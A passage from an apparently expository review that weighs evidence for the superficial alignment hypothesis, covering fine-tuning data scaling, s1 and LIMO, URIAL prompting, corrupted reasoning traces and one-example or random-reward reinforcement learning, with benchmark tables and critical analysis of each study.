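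The ability may still have been latent. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time. If fine-tuning raised its success rate from 1% to 50%, the skill would usually look new in a test with ten attempts. One could reasonably ask whether a model with such a low initial success rate has the skill "in some usable form" at all.

Sun and colleagues conclude that moving from easy to medium problems mainly requires R1's style of reasoning and enough room to use it. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis if R1's long, careful working counts as a format. But that working includes checking intermediate results and backing out of dead ends, which most people would call mathematical skills. Counting them as format would make the hypothesis fit the result, but it would also remove much of the hypothesis's contrast between format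 and capability.

### The same examples on an older model

The strongest evidence for the LIMO hypothesis comes from fine-tuning a model from the previous generation on the same examples. Ye and colleagues used Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and number of parameters as their usual starting model. Alibaba pretrained the newer model on better data, especially for mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, the older model scored 9.2% on the 2024 AIME and the newer one scored 63.3%. (The first version of the paper gave 10.0% and 57.1%.) On MATH500, they scored 65.2% and 95.6%.

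The newer model presumably started ahead, but that cannot explain most of the 54-point gap in final scores. It scored 16.5% before fine-tuning, so its initial lead was at most 16.5 points. At least 37 points of the gap therefore appeared during fine-tuning, when both models saw identical examples.

This result counts against the idea that 800 good traces could teach competition mathematics to any reasonably competent model of that size. It is much better evidence than the small number of examples alone, because the starting model changed while the examples stayed the same. If the examples had contained the whole skill, the older model should have gained more from them.

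Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen2.5 on the 800 examples. AIME scores rose from 2.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 68.3% for the 72-billion-parameter model. This again shows that the starting model matters, but it supports the claim about knowledge less strongly, because a larger model may know more mathematics but may also be better at learning from an example or keeping track of a long calculation.

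The older model's failure is open to a similar objection. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weak models can struggle to learn from long traces. Some researchers get better results by mixing in shorter traces or using a less advanced model as the teacher. So Qwen1.5 may have known more mathematics than its 9.2% suggests, but been unable to learn from examples written by much stronger models. Ruling this out would require fine-tuning Qwen1.5 on traces suited to its level.

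### A starting model with post-training behind it

A more basic problem is that s1 and LIMO both started from an "Instruct" model, which Alibaba had already post-trained, as Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge. *LIMA* started from a base model, so its abilities came either from pretraining or from its 1,000 examples. The abilities of s1 and LIMO could also have come from Alibaba's post-training, which may have taught the model a good deal about solving mathematics problems. These experiments can support the claim that the skill was already in the starting model, but they cannot show that pretraining alone put it there.

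Ye and colleagues credit pretraining for the difference, which is plausible, but their comparison with Qwen1.5 does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training. The models from both generations were chat models that had already been post-trained, and Alibaba could have improved that stage as well as the pretraining data.

For the 7-billion-parameter models, the scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues give some idea of how much each stage contributed:

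| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| After Alibaba's post-training | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| After 1,000 more traces (s1.1) | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% |

On two of the three tests, Alibaba's earlier post-training raised scores more than training on the 1,000 traces did. Part of the gain from Alibaba's post-training may come from better formatting of answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored only 3.3% on MATH500, while its post-trained version scored 57.5%. Such a large gap suggests that the base model often failed to give an answer in a form the scoring software could read. The same may be true, to a lesser extent, of the 7-billion-parameter base model.

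The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter base model on the s1 or LIMO examples. Among the attempts to reproduce R1 that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* compares, only DeepSeek's own distilled models and one other project started from a base model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, so a Qwen2.5 base model can reach this level. But it was trained on about 800,000 examples, so its score doesn't show what a thousand would achieve. The survey cites evidence that post-trained models learn more efficiently than base models, so a base model may well need more than a thousand examples to do as well.

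*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found similar evidence in a newer model. It used the same programming data to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and its base model. The fine-tuned base model scored about 11% behind the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had received none of the extra training, and about 18% behind the best fine-tuned version. The paper's explanation is that Qwen3-8B had acquired "substantial knowledge" in post-training. If so, post-training taught the model more than formats. But the experiment used code and did not test very small datasets, so it is only indirect evidence about s1 and LIMO.

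*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) started from a base model, the open OLMo-2-1B. A minimal amount of fine-tuning taught the model the form of a reasoned answer, and its reasoning improved later, during reinforcement learning. This suggests that learning the form does not give a small model the skill. However, the fine-tuning examples taught only structure, while those used for s1 and LIMO contained full solutions, and the model had about one thirtieth as many parameters as the s1 and LIMO models.

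Even a successful fine-tuning run on a recent base model would be harder to interpret than *LIMA*. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* gives an example of the Qwen3 base model laying out its solution to a programming problem much as an instruction-tuned model would, possibly because its pretraining text included the kind of material that developers once saved for post-training. If a developer moved worked solutions from post-training to pretraining, the skill would come from pretraining, but only because the developer put the data there.

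## Do gains stop after the first thousand examples?

A thousand examples can improve a model a great deal, but that doesn't tell us what ten thousand would do. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, the superficial alignment hypothesis includes three claims, one of which is that performance on a task stops improving after a small number of examples. Zhou and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues both published comparisons that look like such a plateau. Researchers who tried a wider range of dataset sizes, on tasks with checkable answers, mostly found that scores kept rising well past the first thousand examples, although each further example added less.

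### Two apparent plateaus

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rather than the 65-billion-parameter model behind LIMA. They fine-tuned it on samples of their filtered Stack Exchange data, repeatedly doubling the sample until it was 16 times its original size. ChatGPT graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average grade stayed roughly level as the sample grew. Filtering the data for quality raised the grade by half a point without more examples.

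The extra examples all came from one source, and Zhou and colleagues conclude only that adding examples does little unless the prompts also become more diverse. Grades from a language model are also a poor way to detect improvements in ability. In the test by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o, a stronger judge than ChatGPT, strongly preferred a LIMA-tuned model's answers to school mathematics problems, although a model tuned on 1,000 similar problems solved three times as many. ChatGPT's level grades are therefore reasonable evidence that the style of the answers had stopped improving, but not that ability had.

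Muennighoff and colleagues had a better measure, because their benchmarks have right answers. They had picked the 1,000 examples for s1 from a pool of about 59,000. They also fine-tuned the same starting model on the whole pool, and on 1,000 examples drawn from it at random:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
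| Difference, 95% interval (points) | −13.3 to +20.0 | −2.6 to +2.2 | −6.6 to +8.6 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |

On the AIME, the model trained on the full pool solved one more problem out of 30 than the model trained on the smaller set. To get an interval for the difference, the researchers drew 30 problems at random from the contest's 30, allowing repeats, and recorded the difference between the two models. They repeated this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the larger set helped. But it also includes a gain of 20 points, or 21 problems solved instead of 15, so the test doesn't show a plateau either.

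Failing to detect a difference between two models shows that they are equal only if the test would have detected a difference large enough to matter. Suppose we count two models as equal when their scores are within 3 points. The whole interval then has to fit between −3 and +3, but this one extends almost 17 points on either side of its centre. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of problems, so even if the two models were equal, showing it would take over 900 problems, or about thirty years of contests.

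The interval for MATH500 does fit within 3 points, so it is much better evidence of equality, but that test left little room for improvement. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored only 94.3% on it.

The two training sets also differed in more than size. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples, they discarded more than half of the questions that had passed their quality checks, because one of two Qwen models could already solve them. The full pool still included those questions. A fairer test of quantity compares the full pool with 1,000 random examples from it. In that comparison, the model trained on the full pool scored higher on all three benchmarks, by 16.6 points on the AIME. That gain is only five problems, but it suggests that the other 58,000 examples were useful and that careful selection made up for leaving them out.

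### A power law for fine-tuning

Raghavendra and colleagues varied the number of examples much more systematically. They started from base models rather than post-trained ones, which developers had probably already trained on similar tasks. They fine-tuned each of their three smaller models (Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B) on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of a task, or fewer if the examples ran out, with three passes through each set. They covered four tasks, one of them with two different training sets. The last column of the table follows from the curves they fitted for Llama-3 8B.

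| Task and test | Training set | Examples available | Effect of ten times the data on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | GSM8K | 7,500 | × 1.35 |
| Multi-step factual questions (SubQA) | SubQA | 2,700 | × 1.34 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | × 1.10 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Conifer | 5,000 | × 1.21 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Dolly | 15,000 | × 1.12 |

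The fitted curves are power laws of the form

P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. Multiplying D by ten multiplies P by 10^(1/b), so a larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama-3 8B on school mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives:

- at 1,000 examples, 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66) = 19.47 × 2.46 ≈ 48.0%
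- at 10,000 examples, 19.47 × 10,000^(1/7.66) = 19.47 × 3.33 ≈ 64.8%

The curve is close to the measured score of 46.5% at 1,000 examples. Its value at 10,000 is an extrapolation, since the training set has only 7,500 problems. At 7,500, the curve gives 62.4%.

The same curve can look like a plateau or like steady growth, depending on whether gains are measured per example or per tenfold increase in data. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds about 12 points, or 1.4 points per hundred examples. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 17, but only 0.2 points per hundred. Someone who adds a few hundred examples to a set of 1,000 will hardly notice a difference and may well conclude that more data doesn't help.

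There are reasons to doubt the exact formula. It predicts scores above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples, and a score of zero with no examples, which is wrong for any base model that solves even a few problems. With at most five or six dataset sizes per task, it is also hard to distinguish a power law from other curves that rise and gradually flatten. On the multi-step questions, the curve gives 28% at 1,000 examples, whereas the measured score was 36%, though that test has only 100 questions, so chance may explain much of the gap. The finding that matters for the hypothesis, that scores were still rising at the largest dataset sizes, does not depend on the formula.

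Part of the rise in mathematics scores could have come from test problems that had leaked into the pretraining text. To check, Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the mathematics models on GSM1k, a newer, private set of problems, and found a similar trend.

Improvement varied a lot by task. In programming, the fitted curve for Llama-3 8B rises only from 36% at 1,000 examples to 40% at 10,000, which is much nearer to a plateau. Improvement also varied by training set, even on the same test. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, as the test prompts do. Scores rose faster with Conifer examples than with Dolly's more general ones, so how soon a model saturates depends partly on the examples.

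Pretraining still mattered a great deal. Models that did better on a task with few examples stayed ahead as the number grew. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, the fitted curve gives about 69% on school mathematics after 1,000 examples, which is higher than the 8-billion-parameter model reaches with all 7,500. This fits the spirit of the superficial alignment hypothesis well, even though neither model had stopped improving at 1,000 examples.

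### What did the extra examples improve?

The claim that post-training is largely about style would still hold if the later examples had improved only the format of the answers. To test this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that two Llama-3 models gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and all available examples. GPT-4o labelled each wrong answer for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, calculation errors. An answer could have several kinds of error. A correctly formatted mathematics answer had an explanation followed by a fixed separator and the final answer.

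Format errors, as GPT-4o judged them, levelled off by about 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors were still falling with the largest datasets. Most of the later improvement in these tasks was unrelated to format, so the superficial alignment hypothesis describes the first hundred examples well but not the thousands after them.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more strongly with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics) than with format errors (0.93). This adds little evidence, because it compares only four versions of a model. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem also nearly always contains a mistake in reasoning or calculation, so total mistakes and reasoning errors would rise and fall together anyway. In addition, the prompt for labelling reasoning errors included the fact that the answer was incorrect, which may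 have made GPT-4o more likely to report a reasoning error.

The labels don't show whether the model learned to reason better or only became more consistent. Measuring how many problems each version solves at least once in many attempts would help distinguish these. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't run this test, but a later experiment on harder mathematics included it.

### Learning new facts

The claim that a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining needs a different test. Raghavendra and colleagues built one, Facts100, from 100 news events after March 2023, when the pretraining data of Llama-3 8B ends. Each event has a direct question and a multi-step question that builds on it. For example, one direct question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the multi-step question is who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

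They tested the base model and a version that they had first trained on multi-step questions about older facts. They then supplied the news in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned the model on the direct questions, with the event and answer as the response. In the other, they simply put the relevant event in the prompt. These are the scores on the multi-step questions:

| Model | Without the news | After fine-tuning on the news | With the news in the prompt |
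|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| After training on multi-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Fine-tuning taught the base model some facts about the news. Its score on the direct questions rose from 8% to 65%, although this mostly reflects memorisation, because the same questions were in its training data. Its score also tripled on the multi-step questions, which were not in the training data. A model can therefore acquire usable facts after pretraining. This refutes the claim that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, but not the weaker claim that Zhou and colleagues made.

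Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that a model learns new facts better if it has first been trained in reasoning. Their fine-tuning results hardly support this. The model trained in reasoning gained 28 points on the multi-step questions, and the base model gained 25. Most of the gap between their final scores existed before either model was trained on the news.

The results with the news in the prompt are more convincing. The trained model gained 44 points and the base model only 22, although both were given the necessary event. Part of this difference could arise because the base model is generally bad at answering questions. To test that, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on the LIMA data, which raised its score with the news from 34% to 48%, compared with 71% for the trained model. So learning to behave like an assistant accounts for perhaps 14 of the 37 points between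 the base and trained models, and practice on multi-step questions seems to account for the rest. That is evidence against the claim that post-training is largely about style, unless breaking a question into parts counts as style.

### Which mathematics problems need more data?

Results from competition mathematics look similar but show more clearly which problems benefit from more examples. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that s1 and LIMO started from, on between 100 and 20,000 traces from R1 and tested it on the 2024 AIME. They classed 4 of the problems as easy, 10 as medium, 12 as hard and 4 as extremely hard.

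| Traces | All problems | Medium | Hard | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 23% |
| 200 | 31.3% | 58.8% | 3.1% | 53% |
| 500 | 45.0% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 59.6% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 62.9% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 83% |
| 20,000 | 63.8% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 80% |

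On medium problems, performance levels off at about 1,000 examples. On hard problems, accuracy almost doubled between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Sun and colleagues describe the growth as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the data adds a similar number of points, until accuracy levels off near 65% for a public model trained on about a million traces. The models failed the extremely hard problems at every dataset size, apart from one success in 128 attempts with 1,000 traces.

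One of the extremely hard problems is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that all its blue corners land where red ones were. The simplest approach is to consider each possible number of blue corners separately. R1 keeps returning to a more complicated method, inclusion-exclusion over the possible rotations, and often runs into trouble. Since R1 wrote the training traces, it is not surprising that training on more of them didn't help.

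The last column gives the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts (or in 32 attempts at the 1,000-trace size, where Sun and colleagues repeated the training four times). Between 2,000 and 20,000 traces, this share shows no upward trend, while average accuracy on hard problems rose by more than 10 points. Over this range, more data seems to have made the model more consistent at problems it could already sometimes solve, rather than adding a new skill. That fits the view that fine-tuning brings out existing ability. It also counts against the claim that a small number of examples saturates performance, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on that claim.

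The results for the smaller datasets are less reliable. After fine-tuning on 100 traces, the model scored below the 14.6% it had scored before fine-tuning. But Sun and colleagues used the same batch size and number of passes for every dataset, so they updated the model's parameters only about 16 times with 100 traces, compared with about 156 times with 1,000. Some of the apparent benefit of more examples could therefore come from the additional updates.

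### Reasoning data by the million

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, dealt with this problem by adjusting the training settings to the dataset's size. They trained for 13 passes on sets of under 1,000 examples and 5 on the largest sets. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct to find the best way to build an open dataset of reasoning traces. When they increased the dataset from 316 to 31,600 examples without changing how they built it, scores rose strongly. The trend was clearer in mathematics and programming than in science.

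They then built a set of 1.2 million examples. The resulting model scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, which they had not used to make design decisions. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same starting model on that contest after fine-tuning on the 1,000 traces of s1.1, and it scored 21.0%. The two groups ran their tests separately, and the traces came from different teachers, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points.

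The OpenThoughts data improved in more than size between releases. The model trained on the first release, with 114,000 examples, scored 25.3% on the 2025 AIME, and the one trained on the second, with a million, scored 38.7%. The third release was only about a fifth larger than the second, yet the model trained on it scored almost 15 points higher. The third release also had questions from different sources, a different filtering method, and traces written by a different model.

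The data is also less varied than the number of examples suggests. Guha and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question, so the 1.2 million examples cover at most about 75,000 distinct questions. When they held the number of examples fixed, using several answers to each of fewer questions worked about as well as using one answer to each of more questions, and sometimes better. A large dataset can therefore help even when many of its examples answer the same questions.

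Results with the 32-billion-parameter model also suggest that gains continue past the first thousand examples. DeepSeek's distilled version, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 50.0% for s1 without budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match that score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because DeepSeek started from the base model and used R1's traces instead of Gemini's. When Sun and colleagues tested the published models themselves, the gap between DeepSeek's model and s1.1, which was trained on R1's traces, was only about 8 points (64.2% and 56.3%).

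Ye and colleagues report that LIMO's roughly 800 examples produced a better model than the 114,000 examples of the first OpenThoughts release. This would be strong evidence for a plateau, or even for harm from extra data, if it held up. But in tests by Sun and colleagues, the OpenThoughts team's own 32-billion-parameter model, trained on those 114,000 examples, scored 64.2% on the 2024 AIME, and LIMO scored 53.8%. The OpenThoughts model also beat LIMO on MATH500 (90.6% to 86.6%) and GPQA Diamond (61.6% to 58.1%), according to published scores that Sun and colleagues collected from other reports.

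Training settings may explain why the two comparisons disagree. For sets of more than 31,600 examples, Guha and colleagues settled on a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) eight times as high as for sets under 1,000, and batches 16 times as large. A model trained on 114,000 examples with settings that suit 800 may perform poorly for reasons unrelated to the data.

LIMO still does rather well in this comparison. Its competitor used about 140 times as many examples and scored 10 points higher on the AIME and about 4 points higher on each of the other two tests. Returns diminished sharply, but the larger dataset did produce higher scores.

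### Does the hypothesis require saturation?

According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Nathan Lambert, who researches post-training, drew the broader conclusion in 2025 that the hypothesis is incomplete. They say Raghavendra and colleagues reach it by the same reasoning: if a model already has the knowledge and capabilities for a task, its performance should level off after a little fine-tuning, but on many tasks it keeps improving.

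Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this reads too much into an imprecise definition. In their version, the hypothesis says that a pretrained model needs only a little added information to reach a relatively high score on many complex tasks. It doesn't have to be the highest score possible, since the last few points on a task may require an enormous amount of information. They managed to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 78.4% on GSM8K with about as much information as a single image file contains. Even their largest additions barely improved on this, which they take as a sign that saturating the task may need considerably more information. (One could also say that performance had saturated, at least for the methods they tried.)

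The reply is correct about the original definition. Zhou and colleagues wrote that a small set of examples could "sufficiently" tune a model, which does not mean optimally. But the critics' reading was understandable, because *LIMA* presented its flat curve as one of its main findings. Continued gains therefore count mainly against the claim about saturation.

A defender of the hypothesis can also point out that several thousand examples are still very few compared with pretraining. This is fair for the 7,500 short problems in GSM8K, but harder to argue for the largest reasoning datasets. If the 1.2 million OpenThoughts traces are about as long as those in s1, they contain about 5.6 billion tokens. LLaMA's pretraining text was about 250 times larger, but people wouldn't ordinarily call 5.6 billion tokens a small set of examples.

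Without saturation, the hypothesis needs a target score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately decline to choose one. On the fitted curve for Llama-3 8B on school mathematics, the model reaches 45% after about 600 examples and 60% after about 5,500, so whether a small dataset is enough depends on the target. Nothing in the curve indicates that the model switches from showing an old skill to learning a new one at 1,000 examples.

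## Would training signals with less content have worked as well?

A control experiment is a more direct way than counting examples to find out whether the examples taught a skill. Researchers keep the model and the test the same but remove from the training signal whatever was supposed to teach the skill. If the model improves anyway, the missing content cannot have caused the improvement, so the model probably already had the skill. This reasoning doesn't rely on the disputed premise that a few examples cannot teach a complex skill, because anyone can inspect the signal and see what is missing.

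The inference covers only the part of the improvement that remains when the content is removed. If full examples add 20 points to a score and examples without the content add 12, then 12 points did not depend on the content, and the other 8 may have. The training signal must also actually lack the content it appears to lack, which is harder to arrange than one might expect.

### A prompt instead of training

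In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used no training signal at all. They gave several untuned base models a fixed prompt before each question. The 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, contains general instructions and three sample exchanges. The sample questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answers are friendly and well organised, and the last one declines to help with torture and offers constructive advice.

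They tested the models on 1,000 new requests. GPT-4 scored 800 answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the other 200 for safety. These are the averages over all six scores:

| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
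| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On the smaller Llama model, the prompt closed about nine tenths of the gap between the base model and Meta's post-trained version. On the other two models, it did slightly better than the developers' post-training. The three examples contain almost none of the information needed to answer the 1,000 requests, so the models must already have had that information. Post-training may even have made Mistral lose some knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the base model with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta, while the post-trained version answered that the name had not changed.

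The style of the examples strongly affected the scores. With plainly written examples, Llama-2 7B averaged only 3.18. Its accuracy score was 3.56 with these examples and 4.16 with URIAL, although neither prompt gave it new facts. Perhaps the longer format led the model to use more of the information it had already learned, or perhaps GPT-4 rated well-organised answers as more accurate than they were. The second possibility would also make the comparison with post-trained models less impressive. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and they say those tasks may still require fine-tuning.

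"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" also supports the superficial alignment hypothesis by comparing each token in answers from Llama-2's post-trained version with what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same 77.7% of the time, and the actual token was among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. Where the models disagreed, the tokens were often stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember".

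These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the base model was continuing an answer that the post-trained model had started. Even a few different choices can matter. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues compare this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves (*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, 2024). Working out which of the remaining moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

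### Answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned base models on only the responses from the 1,030 LIMA examples. They deleted the prompts, which seem to be the most important part of the data, so nothing showed which response belonged to which request. A language model then compared the outputs of these models with those of the same base models fine-tuned on the complete examples, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

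They also fine-tuned the models on complete examples of a single narrow task:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

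Training on responses alone worked nearly as well as training on the full examples. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that slightly under 10% of the responses begin by restating the request, which could let the model learn the connection between requests and responses anyway. But when they removed most of these restatements, OLMo's win rate hardly changed.

The base models could already match responses to requests. Given a request and two good responses, one of them written for a different request, the Llama base model assigned a higher probability to the right one 80.4% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning on LIMA, the figure was 77.4%. The base model could apparently already distinguish the answer that fitted the question, but it assigned an even higher probability to other kinds of text.

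The single-task results are more surprising. A model trained only on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. But the single-task models' win rates are well below 50%, so varied examples do help. The model trained on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game, which shows that not just any fine-tuning will work.

Hewitt and colleagues then used no training data and instead adjusted Llama's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens. This gave a win rate of 24.4%, about the same as training on the mathematics problems. The answers were coherent but often mediocre. The researchers published three of them and considered only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

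Pretraining data could still explain part of this. Developers increasingly include instructions and responses in pretraining, and Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Llama-2 was trained on some. They chose OLMo as a second model because its developers had not intentionally included any, and the results were similar. This makes it fairly likely that a base model can learn the basics of following instructions from ordinary text.

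### Reasoning traces with the content damaged

Reasoning is a harder case, since a prompt in the right style does not obviously help a model solve a competition problem. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a reasoning trace matter by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for s1 and LIMO, on intact traces and on versions damaged in different ways. The 4,618 original mathematics traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and all reached the right answer. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

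| Training traces | Average score | Change from starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | |
| Intact | 66.3 | +9.6 |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1 | +6.4 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | +6.3 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 | +7.5 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | +5.3 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | −54.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −0.6 |
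| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 | −12.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that training on wrong answers lowered scores by only 3.2 points compared with training on right ones. That is a third of the improvement from the intact traces, so it isn't negligible, but 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from three problems on the 2024 AIME. On MATH500, which is much larger, the two models scored 88.6% and 89.2%.

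The s1 training set also included incorrect solutions, though less deliberately. Muennighoff and colleagues found that only 53.6% of its solutions were correct, yet the model trained on it improved considerably. Correct final answers therefore seem to be a fairly small part of what a trace contributes.

However, a trace that reaches a wrong answer may contain pages of valid reasoning and a single mistake. The traces with random digits can also preserve information about the correct arithmetic. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, a given digit is still correct 37% of the time, because 30% are left alone and a tenth of the replacements match by chance. Each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time, so the correct digit is still the best prediction if the model can tell from the context what it should be. When every digit is random, all ten are equally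 likely, and the model learns to write nonsense.

That collapse also shows why a damaged signal is harder to interpret when it fails than when it works. Qwen's score of 2.7 doesn't show that it couldn't do arithmetic before training, since the training plainly harmed it. The shuffled traces raise the same problem. They contain all the original steps, so their failure suggests that the model needs to see the steps in a sensible order. But they also teach the model to put steps in a senseless order. After this training, over 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

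The experiment does rule out a very shallow version of the format explanation, because the model trained on shuffled traces produced long responses full of reflective phrases and was no better at mathematics. Correct mathematical content wasn't enough either. The model's MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4% when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary short solutions instead of long traces. The long traces seem to help by showing how one step leads to the next, including how to recover from a mistake. The controls don't show whether Qwen could already reason this way before fine-tuning.

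### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning can give a model much less information than training on reasoning traces does. When the problems have checkable answers, the model produces all of the reasoning itself, and the only feedback on each solution is whether its final answer is right.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the data to a single problem, which the model attempted over and over. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, the same score that it reached after training on 1,209 problems. (They picked the saved version of each model that did best on the tests, which flatters both results.)

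Another problem worked nearly as well, and it is simple. The pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the model has to find the speed from a given pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The base model already gave that answer in 57.8% of attempts. The official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. It is hard to see how practising this problem could teach a model to solve hundreds of others in algebra, geometry and number theory.

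Most of the gain did not require a correct answer. The table shows the same base model's results with various training signals. The middle rows use a single problem, the one about the sail.

| Signal | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% |
| Training only to make word choice more varied | 63.4% |
| Reward for a readable final answer, right or wrong | 65.4% |
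| Reward for the correct answer | 72.8% |
| Reward for correct answers to 1,209 problems | 73.6% |

A reward for giving any readable answer produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained by training on the single problem. The base model scored low partly because it often failed to finish. About 40% of its responses ended in repetition, and only 60% had a final answer in the required box. Wang and colleagues checked whether the model was solving problems but leaving out the box, and it mostly wasn't. The format reward therefore seems to have worked by getting the model to reach an answer at all. They argue that the remaining 7.4 points reflect better reasoning, and that the base model already had this ability.

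The reward mattered to some extent. With the official answer changed to 4, which the model could learn to produce, its score reached only 57.0%. With the answer changed to an extremely large number that the model never guessed, the score reached 64.4%, about the same as after training with no reward for answers.

Other models gained less. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on 1,209 problems did no better, at 43.2%. The larger set was clearly better for a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces. That model's average over six benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 49.1% with 1,209. One problem may be enough to fix an obvious weakness, but a model that already reasons well may improve more with a larger set.

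*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. One mathematics problem could hardly have taught the model those subjects, so the training presumably brought out knowledge the model already had or improved how the model used it.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so a solution's quality had no effect on whether training encouraged it. The model's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding format alone.

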